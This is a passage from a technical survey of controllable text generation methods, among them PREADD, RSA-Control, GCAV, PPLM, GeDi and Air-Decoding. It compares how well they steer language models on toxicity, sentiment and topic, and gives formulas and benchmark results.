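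The weak point is how well the hidden Markov model imitates the language model. The opening of a text can affect its predictions only through the hidden state, and 4,096 states can carry at most 12 bits of information. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, give the example "they fired the coach after just one". Changing "coach" to "employee" should make "season" and "game" less likely as the next word, but an ordinary hidden Markov model's predictions barely changed.

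Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA) takes the large model's own representation of the text so far and uses a small added layer to turn it into probabilities for the hidden states. The later steps are unchanged, so the program can still reuse its table. The 12-bit limit remains, but the bits are better chosen. Perplexity fell by 60% on the next token and by 10 to 15% over longer continuations.

This made almost no difference to detoxification. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 1.5%, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary hidden Markov model, which left little room for improvement. The improvement was clearer when the text had to contain certain keywords. Both versions included them every time, but LTLA's sentences were closer to those written by people. Attributes that depend more on context than toxicity does might benefit more, though Yidou-Weng and colleagues did not test sentiment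 or topic.

The same approach can supply the token count needed to control length. Yidou-Weng and colleagues say their model can compute exactly the probability that a text will end within the next $k$ tokens. Deng and colleagues pair a hidden Markov model with an automaton, a simple machine that tracks how many tokens a passage has used and how many it may still use. A token gets a future factor of zero if no permitted ending can be reached from it. They controlled short passages this way, with answers of one to five tokens in one task. In the longest test of LTLA, on texts of 1,000 tokens, the calculation extended 128 tokens ahead.

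## Experiments in which a model steers its own sentiment and topic

None of the studies below repeated the 2022 method with prompts for sentiment or topic. That would involve, for example, finding prompts that make a model write gloomy text, fine-tuning a copy of the model on that text, and inverting the copy's preferences. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* is similar in that its model finds and rewrites its own toxic text, but it covers only toxicity and uses the rewritten text for fine-tuning.

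Researchers have instead tested methods related to the 2022 one. In these, the guidance comes from the same model under a different prompt or from its internal activations. Researchers have properly measured how well these methods control sentiment, with fairly good results, but have reported little beyond examples for topic.

### One model with two prompts

The most direct test comes from Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*. Their method, prefix-adaptive decoding, runs the same model twice at every step, once on the text so far and once with an extra sentence, the prefix $r$, in front of it. The effect of the prefix on a token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

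$$d(x_t)=\ln P(x_t\mid r,x_{<t})-\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The program adds $\alpha\,d(x_t)$ to the token's original log-probability, which gives

$$\tilde P(x_t)\propto P(x_t\mid r,x_{<t})^{\alpha}\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})^{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the prefix has no effect, and $\alpha=1$ is ordinary prompting. Larger values exaggerate its effect, and negative values steer the text away from the prefix. Suppose a film review has reached "The acting is", and the model gives "dull" a probability of 0.5, "fine" 0.3 and "superb" 0.2. Adding a prefix describing the text as positive changes these to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The probability of "superb" rises to 0.42 at $\alpha=2$ and falls to 0.13 at $\alpha=-1$.

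This is the DExperts formula without any trained guide models. The prompted model acts as the expert and the unprompted model as the anti-expert when $\alpha$ is positive, and they swap roles when it is negative.

Pei and colleagues used OPT-6.7B, a model not trained to follow instructions. To reduce toxicity and gender bias, they prompted for each unwanted attribute with a prefix, such as "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes," and set $\alpha$ to −1. For sentiment, they prompted for the desired attribute with "The following text exhibits a very positive sentiment and/or opinion" or its negative counterpart, and set $\alpha$ to 2.

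The PREADD paper compared its method with plain prompting and with FUDGE, which used a small classifier trained on labelled text. For sentiment, the plain prompt was the same sentence that PREADD used. For toxicity and bias, it was a negated version of PREADD's sentence.

| Method | Toxicity, random prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Gender bias | Positive reviews turned negative | Negative reviews turned positive |
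|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.152 | 0.375 | 0.201 | 16.8% | 14.1% |
| Plain prompt | 0.200 | 0.441 | 0.254 | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.201 | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| PREADD | 0.134 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 63.1% | 62.4% |

The toxicity columns are average Perspective scores over 1,000 prompts each. Asking the model not to be toxic made it more toxic. PREADD, which asks the model to be toxic and subtracts the effect of that request, made it less toxic, lowering the score on toxic prompts by a fifth. Human raters judged 400 continuations from each system and found 56% of the unsteered ones toxic, compared with 44% for PREADD. The differences in fluency and relevance were within the range of chance. On random prompts, PREADD did no better than FUDGE. A variant that used the most similar of 1,000 toxic sentences as the prefix for each prompt scored 0.122, which was not a significant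 improvement on FUDGE either.

The gender bias result is weaker than it looks. Pei and colleagues cut off sentences about 40 occupations before a pronoun and measured how far the probability of a female pronoun was from 0.5. PREADD moved "mechanic" from 0.28 to 0.51, as intended, but it also moved "hairdresser" from 0.70 to 0.75 and "supervisor" from 0.56 to 0.68. In the full results, the probability rose for 33 of the 40 occupations, and eight of the ten that started above 0.5 moved further from it. The average bias fell because the method mostly made female pronouns more likely and most occupations had started below 0.5. Subtracting an attribute moves the text in one direction, which is a problem when the goal is balance.

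Pei and colleagues took the first 32 tokens of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews and tried to generate continuations with the opposite sentiment. They scored the continuations using a classifier that was 96% accurate on other reviews. PREADD succeeded slightly more than 60% of the time in both directions, roughly twice as often as plain prompting and 7 to 10 percentage points more often than FUDGE. Results were similar with a second model, GPT-J-6B. PREADD's success rate at turning positive reviews negative was 58%, compared with 33% for plain prompting and 50% for FUDGE.

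PREADD therefore beat plain prompting on the main measure of every task. On sentiment, though, it lost on fluency and relevance. Its perplexity was 67 to 68, compared with 51 to 54 for the plain prompt, and the continuations had less to do with the openings. One of them rescued a review that had called a film "barely watchable" by praising "the plumpness of the panda main character". (FUDGE's perplexity was far lower, at 23 to 25, but it sampled from only the 100 most probable tokens while the others sampled from the whole vocabulary.)

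The text also tended to become incoherent at control strengths ($\alpha$) above about 2.5 in either direction, mainly when the aim was to add an attribute. Pei and colleagues attribute this to nonsense tokens. If a prefix makes such a token ten times more likely, $\alpha=2.5$ multiplies its weight by about 300. They suggest removing improbable tokens before steering, much as the 2022 method does.

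### Self-debiasing and an imaginary listener

Prompting a model for unwanted text and then suppressing it predates PREADD. In 2021, Timo Schick, Sahana Udupa and Hinrich Schütze introduced a version called self-debiasing, which uses a negative prompt to identify tokens that are likely to be toxic, then lowers their probability. In *RSA-Control*, Wang and Demberg (2024) tested self-debiasing against their own method, which compares several prompts.

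RSA stands for Rational Speech Acts, a theory of how speakers and listeners reason about each other. Wang (2025), in a later article also called *RSA-Control*, illustrates it with a girl who says "my friend has glasses" when two men are in view, one with glasses and one with both glasses and a hat. A listener will assume she means the man without the hat, because she would have mentioned the hat if she meant the other man.

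RSA-Control applies this to attributes. The program prompts a model for the wanted attribute and, separately, for each unwanted alternative. An imaginary listener starts with no preference among these attributes and updates after every token. With $S$ for the prompted model's probabilities and $L$ for the listener's belief, the update is

$$L(a\mid x_{\le t})=\frac{S(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)\,L(a\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{a'}S(x_t\mid x_{<t},a')\,L(a'\mid x_{<t})}$$

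The program then multiplies the main model's probability for each token by $L(a\mid x_{\le t})^{\alpha}$. GeDi has nearly the same structure, but uses guides trained on labelled text instead of the prompted model.

For toxicity, the strength $\alpha$ ranged from 10 to 25, far above the value of 1 that follows from Bayes' rule. If the listener gives the desired attribute a probability of 0.55 after one word and 0.45 after another, a power of 10 multiplies the relative weight of the better word by more than 7. The method probably needs this amplification because the prompted model, GPT-2 Small, has limited accuracy, averaging about 76% across six kinds of toxic text. The method also adjusts the strength at each token, within the chosen range. It adds more if the basic strength has had little effect on the attribute, and less if it has already pushed the text towards improbable words.

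The toxicity test used GPT-2 Large and 1,199 especially toxic prompts, with one continuation for each.

| Method | Needs a trained guide | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | no | 51.9% | 27.5 |
| Prompt asking for clean language | no | 58.4% | 28.8 |
| Self-debiasing | no | 27.8% | 39.3 |
| RSA-Control, strength 10–20 | no | 25.7% | 38.6 |
| RSA-Control, strength 15–25 | no | 22.0% | 42.5 |
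| DExperts | yes | 9.8% | 40.5 |
| GeDi | yes | 8.2% | 50.5 |

Self-debiasing nearly halved the share of toxic continuations, and RSA-Control did slightly better at a similar perplexity. But DExperts cut the share to less than half of RSA-Control's best figure, at a slightly lower perplexity. GPT-2's ability to recognise toxicity from a prompt is useful, but it is a poor substitute for a large set of labelled comments.

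Wang and Demberg also measured stereotypes, using pairs of sentences, one of them stereotyped. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time. RSA-Control lowered GPT-2 Large's preference for it from 62% to 46% for race. For nationality, the rate was already close to balanced at 48%, and RSA-Control lowered it to 38%. PREADD had overshot in the same way with hairdressers and supervisors.

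Their third experiment tested readability by asking Llama-2-7b-chat, an instruction-following model, to summarise news articles for a primary-school student. On a standard scale of reading ease, the ordinary summaries scored 53.6. Naming the audience in the prompt raised this to 76.1, and adding RSA-Control raised it to 79.6. For more formal summaries, the prompt lowered the score by 1.8 points and RSA-Control lowered it by another 2.9. Human annotators who ranked the summaries noticed RSA-Control's extra effect in both directions.

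A decoding-time method has less to add when the model already follows the prompt. RSA-Control increased the plain prompt's effect by only about a sixth when the goal was simpler text, but more than doubled it when the goal was formal text, where the prompt alone had done little.

### A flipped sign

In *DetoxiGen*, the method that Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, the main model and its anti-expert share the same weights. The anti-expert differs only in having 100 trainable vectors in front of the text, which act like an invisible prompt. Niu and colleagues trained these vectors on about 160,000 toxic comments, so the method is only partly self-guided. With $P$ for the main model and $P_{\text{tox}}$ for the anti-expert, the new probability is

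$$\tilde P=P+\alpha\,(P-P_{\text{tox}})$$

The program applies this only to the tokens that nucleus sampling would keep, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. With $\alpha=5$, the share of ordinary prompts for which GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 11.5%. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 25.5 to 27.5.

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, produced toxic text for 12.4% of prompts when its anti-expert shared its weights, and for 23% when the anti-expert was a version of GPT-2 Small. This is some of the best evidence that a model is a good source of guidance for itself.

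Niu and colleagues write that the method can produce any desired style, and that "all we need to do is flip the sign" of the correction, which would make the formula $P+\alpha\,(P_{\text{style}}-P)$. They did not test this, as all their experiments are about toxicity.

Flipping the formula may do more harm than expected. At $\alpha=5$, the original formula drops every token that the anti-expert makes at least 20% more likely, which should leave plenty of ordinary words on most shortlists. The flipped formula drops every token that the style guide makes at least 20% *less* likely, which could include many of the ordinary words a sentence needs. It also has no second guide to cancel out the film vocabulary that a guide trained on cheerful film reviews would add.

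### Steering with concept vectors

Activation steering acts before the model has produced any probabilities. Each layer of a language model turns the text into vectors of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called GCAV, which finds the direction that corresponds to an attribute and shifts the activations along it.

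To find the direction for toxicity, they write about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a request for an insulting comment and a request for a polite one. They run the prompts through the model, record the activations at each layer, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gives an activation $e$ the probability

$$P(e)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(w^{\top}e+b)\right)}$$

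and the concept vector is $v=w/\lVert w\rVert$, the direction in which this probability rises fastest. One version, GCAV-Input, uses all the prompts. GCAV-Output uses only those whose responses really had or lacked the attribute.

During generation the program replaces $e$ with $e+\varepsilon v$. It chooses the smallest change that brings the classifier's probability down to a limit $p_0$:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}-b-w^{\top}e}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

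If the probability is already below the limit, $\varepsilon$ is zero. Suppose $w$ has length 2, the limit is 10%, and the classifier's score $w^{\top}e+b$ is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. Then $\varepsilon=(-2.2-3)/2=-2.6$. If the score were −3, a probability of 5%, GCAV would leave the activation unchanged. Adding an attribute works the same way, but with a lower limit instead of an upper one. SASA also uses a flat boundary in a model's internal space, but it chooses among tokens by their distance from the boundary, while GCAV moves the activation across it.

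Zhang and colleagues tested toxicity on the 1,000 most toxic prompts from the PREADD study. To test sentiment, they asked for positive continuations of the openings of 1,000 negative film reviews, but they did not report a sentiment figure for the unsteered models. Activation addition, one of their baselines, adds a vector of fixed length.

| Test | Unsteered | Plain prompt | Activation addition | GCAV-Input | GCAV-Output |
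|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.162 | 0.123 | 0.088 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7b | 0.415 | 0.445 | 0.403 | 0.349 | 0.396 |
| Sentiment success, Llama-2-7b-chat | – | 0.528 | 0.424 | 0.501 | 0.557 |
| Sentiment success, Llama-2-7b | – | 0.478 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.483 |
| Topic and style | – | – | – | examples only | examples only |

GCAV-Output halved the toxicity of the chat model but barely changed that of the base model. On sentiment, it scored three points higher than a plain prompt on the chat model and half a point higher on the base model. If these scores are shares of 1,000 continuations, chance could easily produce either gap. On the base model, a logit-based method called language model arithmetic scored 0.496 on sentiment, slightly more than GCAV, although the paper's text describes GCAV as consistently ahead of the baselines. Language model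 arithmetic had a much higher perplexity, however, at 45 compared with 4 for GCAV.

For topic and style, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a separate model, write the contrasting prompts because no dataset existed. They then gave three examples of the steered chat model's answers. When steered towards sport and asked to introduce a building, it described a stadium. When steered towards film, it refused to explain how to make a bomb because this was "not within my programming or ethical film", where the word should have been "guidelines". When steered towards informality, it included giggles and winks in its description of a building. These examples leave little doubt that a vector can change the subject, but they don't show how often it works or how often it inserts a topic word where it doesn't belong. The only topic scores come from an experiment that steered topic, formality and sentiment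 together.

The evidence that GCAV adapts its strength to each prompt is also weak. GCAV steered more toxic prompts more strongly, but the correlation between toxicity and steering strength was only 0.23 for GCAV-Input and 0.15 for GCAV-Output.

### Why vectors and logits can do the same thing

Activation steering looks quite different from adding and subtracting logits, but the two can be equivalent. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which each context has its own vector and a single output layer turns vectors into logits. Their steering vector is the average vector of texts with the attribute minus the average vector of texts without it. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, adding this vector with strength $\alpha$ gives

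$$P_\alpha(z\mid c)\propto P(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of token $z$ in texts with the attribute, minus its average in texts without it. This is the expert and anti-expert formula again, with two averages in place of two trained guides.

It also explains why strong steering makes text repetitive. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.90, "happy" 0.09 and "ecstatic" 0.01, and the values of $M$ for joy are 0, 2 and 3. At $\alpha=2$, "happy" rises to 0.50 and "ecstatic" to 0.41. At $\alpha=3$, "happy" falls to 0.31 while "ecstatic" rises to 0.69. As the strength increases further, the probability of the most extreme word approaches 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way, and they found the same pattern in real language models. They also prove that, in the simplified model,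 the loss in general prediction quality grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small.

The experiments included three topics. When the vectors were applied at very high strength, the ten most probable tokens included "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics, "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine, and "software" and "automated" for coding. So the vectors point towards the right vocabulary, although at that strength the model could not write an article on any topic.

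### Which attributes a vector can reach

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes a test that predicts, without any training, whether a steering vector will work for a given attribute. A language model's last step turns the final layer's activations into logits. Billa applies the same step to the activations of earlier layers and counts how often the correct next token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of", has the highest logit. He calls the result linear accessibility.

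To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For 24 of these families, he could measure how much a steering vector raised the probability of the target answer. On Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between a concept's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86. On four other models, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.91.

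Concepts with no accessibility inflate these correlations, because they almost never have a steering effect. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 on three models, but only about 0.5 on the other two.

Sentiment did poorly on Gemma-2-2B, with an accessibility of 0.13, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by only 2 percentage points. Continent had an accessibility of 0.41 and an effect of 20 points. None of the families was about toxicity, and the closest one, "dangerous" or "safe", had an accessibility of zero and almost no effect.

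This should not count for much against steering sentiment, because Billa's test measures whether a vector can make the model answer "positive" instead of "negative", and a cheerful review need not contain either word. PREADD made OPT's reviews far more positive without requiring the model to name the sentiment. Billa suggests a different measure for attributes like sentiment that are spread over many tokens. He also points to work at Anthropic that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with effects on the model's behaviour.

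Billa also found that classifiers trained on the activations could recognise the target answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. This is more troubling for methods like GCAV, because it shows that a classifier can be accurate even where its direction fails to steer the model. For sentiment, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the layers with the most accurate classifiers were roughly the ones where steering worked best. Those layers came just after the tenth of 32, whereas in most of Billa's tests steering worked only in the last layers. Changing the tone of a whole passage may well require steering at a different layer from changing the next word.

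### Removing one pole and adding one topic

The results may be mixed because removing an attribute with two poles is easier than adding one of many topics. This explanation assumes both that removing an attribute is easier than adding one and that control is easier when there are fewer alternatives, and the evidence for both assumptions is weak.

The 2022 experiments suggest that removing an attribute is easier than adding one, at least with a short list of candidates. GCAV's results on the chat model are consistent with this, since it halved toxicity but hardly beat a plain prompt on positive sentiment. PREADD's results suggest the opposite. Removing toxicity lowered the share of toxic continuations from 56% to 44%, while adding positive sentiment raised the share of successes from 14% to 62%. Adding sentiment raised perplexity by about a third, compared with a tenth for removing toxicity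 on the toxic prompts, but PREADD's steering was also twice as strong for sentiment.

Having only two possible answers is not enough to ensure strong steering. All of Billa's controlled families have exactly two, and the steering effects still range from nothing to 20 points. Topics don't seem to need an opposite. Zhang and colleagues contrasted each topic with prompts about other topics, and the steered model talked about stadiums. Having many possible answers may still weaken a vector. Billa lists it among the likely causes of weak steering, and when he compared concepts that differed in the number of answers and in other respects, accessibility no longer predicted which ones he could steer.

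Pei et al. and Zhang et al. both removed toxicity and added sentiment, so we can't tell from their scores whether a difference comes from the direction of steering or from the attribute. A fair test would use one model and one method to steer away from negative sentiment, towards positive sentiment, away from a topic and towards a topic, at matched strengths.

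## Experiments with separately trained guides for sentiment and topic

Researchers have tested separately trained guides on sentiment and topic since 2019, mostly with versions of GPT-2, and many of the scores below are therefore out of date. However, these experiments measured topic control, which the self-guided experiments did not.

### How each guide produces its signal

In the table, $P$ is the base model's probability for a candidate token, and the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

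| Method | Guide | What the program computes |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | small classifier or word list | $\Delta H\leftarrow\Delta H+\alpha\,\dfrac{\nabla\ln P(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla\ln P(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$ |
| GeDi | language model that reads a label first | $P\cdot P_{\text{GeDi}}(a\mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$ |
| FUDGE | classifier of unfinished text | $P\cdot P_{\text{class}}(a\mid x_{\le t})$ |
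| DExperts | expert and anti-expert | $P\cdot(P^+/P^-)^{\alpha}$ |
| RAD | reward model | $P\cdot e^{\beta r(x_{\le t})}$ |

Four of the five methods multiply the base model's probabilities by a factor. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other, PPLM, which changes the model's activations instead. These activations, written $H$, are the vectors that the model stores about earlier tokens and uses to predict the next one. PPLM calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to $H$ would most increase the classifier's probability for the attribute. It moves $H$ a short way in that direction, repeats this 3 to 10 times, and then picks a token. Unchecked, this soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly, so PPLM also penalises departures from the unsteered model's predictions and mixes some of those predictions back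 in.

PPLM's sentiment classifier is a single layer with about 1,000 parameters per class. For topics, PPLM needs no training. Someone writes a list of words about a topic such as space, and $P(a)$ is the total probability the model assigns to those words.

GeDi's guide is a copy of GPT-2 Medium that Krause and colleagues fine-tuned on texts with a label in front. They trained it to classify texts correctly as well as to predict words. With this mixed training, 74% of generated texts matched the requested topic, compared with 61% when the guide was trained only to predict words.

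FUDGE's classifier has to score each candidate token as a continuation of the text, so in practice the program tries only the one or two hundred most probable tokens. Haikang Deng and Colin Raffel introduced reward-augmented decoding (RAD) in 2023. For each candidate on a shortlist, their reward model takes the text so far plus that candidate and returns a number $r$, and the program adds $\beta r$ to the candidate's logit.

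### Results from the GPT-2 years

Dathathri and colleagues asked human raters whether PPLM's texts had the requested topic or sentiment. They also tested the much simpler method of generating several texts with the model and keeping the one the guide scored highest.

| | On topic | Right sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, one text | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Unsteered, best of several | 15.8% | 41.5% |
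| Steered, one text | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Steered, best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% |

Picking the best of several unsteered texts improved sentiment control as much as steering did, but barely improved topic control. GPT-2 fairly often writes negative texts by chance, but it rarely writes about religion when prompted with "The potato". Selection can only choose from what the model produces, so steering is needed more for topic than for sentiment.

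Dathathri and colleagues also used their guides to reweight the next-token probabilities without changing the activations. This put 36% of texts on topic, compared with 48% for PPLM, and for sentiment it did no better than the unmodified model. Reweighting from a word list promotes only the listed words, while PPLM's change to the activations also promoted related words. For example, one text steered towards science mentioned a question that had puzzled philosophers before it used "laws", its first word from the list. Control varied a good deal between topics, with religion, science and politics easier than computers and space.

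PPLM reduced toxicity most on the adversarial triggers. On ordinary openings that named an ethnic or religious group, the results were mixed. The share of toxic texts fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

Krause and colleagues tested whether a GeDi guide trained on film reviews could set the tone of a novel. They gave GPT-2 XL the openings of 50 book chapters and had people rate the continuations for positivity from 1 to 5. The unsteered model scored 3.18. GeDi scored 3.65 when steering toward positive sentiment and 1.98 toward negative, compared with 3.53 and 2.62 for PPLM. When the guide generated the text itself instead of steering GPT-2 XL, raters thought more than half of the results resembled film reviews. With steering, the figure was between 2% and 7%, so most of the film vocabulary cancelled out, as the formula predicts.

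GeDi lowered the average toxicity rating from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3, with no loss of quality. It also raised relevance ratings for four news topics on a scale of 1 to 5, from 1.95 to 4.41 for business, 1.31 to 3.81 for sport, 1.97 to 3.45 for science and 2.75 to 3.99 for world news. Given only a topic word, such as "climate" or "cars", the guide could also steer towards topics missing from its training data. Krause and colleagues report that this worked very well after short, neutral openings and less well after longer ones, but they give examples and no scores.

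The other three methods had narrower original tests. Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on sentiment and toxicity, but not topic. Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on topic, couplets and the formality of translations. Deng and Raffel tested RAD on toxicity and sentiment. RAD is the reward-model method that SASA narrowly beat on Llama-2-7b.

### Pushing in the wrong places

Each of these methods can steer more strongly, but the text gets worse when it does. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which PPLM steers "The potato" towards military topics. At a low strength, the text is about vegetables in Europe. At three times that strength, it calls the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and ends in "war war for war". Just before the mistake, GPT-2's own top candidates were crops, vegetables and fruits.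 No military word fitted there, but PPLM steered towards one anyway.

Their remedy, CAT-PAW, lets the control strength vary from one token to the next. In its simpler version, with a keyword list $W$ and a threshold $\tau$, the strength at position $t$ is

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda}{\tau}\sum_{w\in W}P(w\mid x_{<t})$$

The steering strength doubles when the keywords' combined probability is twice the threshold, and falls to a tenth when it is a tenth of the threshold. In the potato text, the steering stayed weak until the words "the British", after which GPT-2 already gave "army" and "navy" some probability. The steered text then described the potato as food for the British navy. For detoxification, the list contains toxic words, so the program intervenes only where one is likely to appear.

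Gu and colleagues added this to four existing methods and measured how much perplexity rose as the text became more positive. The table shows the rise for each 10-point gain in the probability that a classifier labels the text positive.

| Method | Alone | With CAT-PAW |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| GeDi | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| FUDGE | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| DExperts | 6.5 | 3.0 |

The drawback also shrank for PPLM and FUDGE on all six topics tested, and it nearly disappeared for detoxification. These improvements are large, but the test was small. The sentiment experiment used two openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", chosen because GPT-2 almost never continues them cheerfully. Human raters scored the texts from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and even the best version averaged only 0.23. For topics, the automatic score counted the same keywords that the guides promote, so it is a poor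 check on whether a text is about the topic.

The approach suits detoxification especially well because the program should step in where the base model leans towards a toxic word. When the aim is to add a topic, it could take a long time for the base model to lean towards that topic. Words with several meanings can also cause the program to make mistakes. For example, "tank" and "company" are on the military list, and the gains for that topic were among the smaller ones.

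### Attribute collapse

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Air-Decoding* that perplexity stays fairly low up to some critical control strength. Beyond it, fluency drops so fast that the text becomes useless, which they call attribute collapse. One negative film review generated beyond that point consists largely of the word "wasted".

They trace the collapse to an imbalance in the guide. Their example is a positive continuation of "The painting". Suppose the positive guide gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, and the negative guide gives them 0.01 and 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the text is positive is $0.1/(0.1+0.01)=0.91$ after "good" and $0.03/(0.03+0.05)=0.375$ after "of". The program then raises these probabilities to the power $\omega$, the control strength. At $\omega=10$, this step alone favours "good" over "of" by a factor of about 7,000, although "The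 painting good" is ungrammatical.

Air-Decoding replaces each guide's probability with a compressed version before comparing them:

$$\tilde P(x_t)=-\frac{1}{\ln P(x_t)}$$

This keeps the tokens in the same order and moves their values closer together. The value for "good" is now 0.434 under the positive guide and 0.217 under the negative one, and the values for "of" are 0.285 and 0.334. The chance of a positive text becomes 0.67 for "good" and 0.46 for "of", and at $\omega=10$ the factor in favour of "good" drops from 7,000 to 40.

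This is only part of the explanation. Zhong and colleagues use strengths of up to 140, at which even the compressed numbers would favour "good" by a factor of $10^{22}$. That would overwhelm any base model's preferences, so real guides must disagree much less about ordinary words than the example suggests. The formula also weakens the push towards rare words most, a useful property that the example leaves out. If the guides give a word probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.000001, the preference is tenfold, as it is for "good", and without compression both words score 0.91. With compression the rare word scores only 0.55. Collapsed text is full of unusual, strongly flavoured words, so weakening the push towards rare words may be what prevents collapse. Zhong and colleagues leave the underlying reason to future work.

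At high strength and without compression, only about 1% of the 200 most probable tokens were also among the top 200 of both the base model and the guide. With compression, the share was about 10%. That is still only about 20 tokens, but it gives the program some candidates that are both on target and grammatical.

### One method on three tasks

Air-Decoding uses the base model itself for its guides rather than training a second model. It puts 20 trainable vectors, called a prefix, in front of the text, much as DetoxiGen does. Zhong and colleagues trained one prefix per class on 5,000 examples, using film reviews for sentiment, news articles for topic (world, sport, business and science) and online comments for toxicity.

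| Task | Measure | Prefix alone | Air-Decoding, GPT-2 Medium | Air-Decoding, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | accuracy | 62.2% | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| | perplexity | 38.5 | 26.7 | 18.6 |
| Topic | accuracy | 72.7% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| | perplexity | 64.4 | 31.2 | 22.3 |
| Detoxification | average toxicity | 0.492 | 0.185 | 0.216 |
| | perplexity | 92.2 | 48.3 | 38.9 |

In the "prefix alone" condition, the model wrote with the trained vectors in front of the text and no comparison between guides. Most of the control clearly comes from the comparison and the amplification. At these settings, GeDi was nearly as accurate as Air-Decoding on sentiment and topic, but its perplexity was 170 on sentiment and 104 on topic, high enough that its fluency had collapsed.

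Human raters scored the two tasks almost equally, at 4.07 out of 5 for topic and 4.03 for sentiment. On other measures, topic control looks like the greater achievement. A random guess would be right one time in four for topic and one time in two for sentiment, and topic control needed a strength of only 60, compared with 140 for sentiment. But the classifier that scored topics was trained on other articles from the same news collection as the prefixes, so text that merely sounded like that collection would have scored well. The sentiment test was harder because the classifier was trained on Yelp reviews and the prefixes on film reviews.

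Air-Decoding helped least with detoxification. Its toxicity of 0.185 was barely better than the 0.200 of DExperts, and a method that trains its prompts with the help of a classifier reached 0.148, though on the larger model. Leaving out the compression could lower toxicity further, at some loss of fluency. Collapse was serious for sentiment but milder for topic. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because the news collection is better balanced, but they did not test it.

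The three tasks also needed different amounts of labelled text. Topic accuracy reached 90% with 1,000 examples per topic, and more data hardly helped beyond 2,000. Sentiment control kept improving up to about 5,000 examples, and with fewer than 500 the compression no longer prevented perplexity from rising. Unexpectedly, at high strength, toxicity guides trained on fewer than 1,000 comments produced less toxic text than those trained on 5,000.

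### Why control fades in long texts

These experiments all used short passages, 50 tokens in Air-Decoding's case. In *LaPA²* (originally called DTPA), Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let Air-Decoding continue to 512 tokens and found that it gradually lost control.

| Air-Decoding, GPT-2 Medium | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens with LaPA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy | 96.1% | 94.0% | 89.1% | 94.3% |
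| Sentiment perplexity | 27.0 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 33.7 |
| Topic accuracy | 96.2% | 87.0% | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| Topic perplexity | 28.8 | 23.3 | 22.7 | 32.5 |

Most of the loss was in the later part of the text. In the 512-token passages, 92% of first halves had the requested sentiment, compared with 75% of second halves.

Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. For each new token, the model distributes a total weight of 1 across all earlier tokens, including the prefix. If every token received equal weight, a prefix of length $l_{\text{pre}}$ in a sequence of length $l$ would receive $l_{\text{pre}}/l$ of the total. For a 20-token prefix, that is 25% in an 80-token sequence and 4% in a 500-token sequence. The measured share followed this kind of curve closely, even though real attention is far from uniform.

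LaPA² adds $\alpha\ln(l/l_{\text{pre}})$ to the prefix's attention scores, which multiplies its weight by $(l/l_{\text{pre}})^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the multiplier at 500 tokens is 5, which raises the prefix's share of attention from 4% to 17%. The share still shrinks as the text grows, but more slowly. For Air-Decoding, the program also boosts the original prompt in the same way when it runs the base model, to keep the text relevant to the prompt.

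At 512 tokens, this restored about three quarters of the lost sentiment accuracy but only a fifth of the lost topic accuracy. Perplexity rose by about half in both cases, which is more than the "moderate" increase Yang and colleagues describe.

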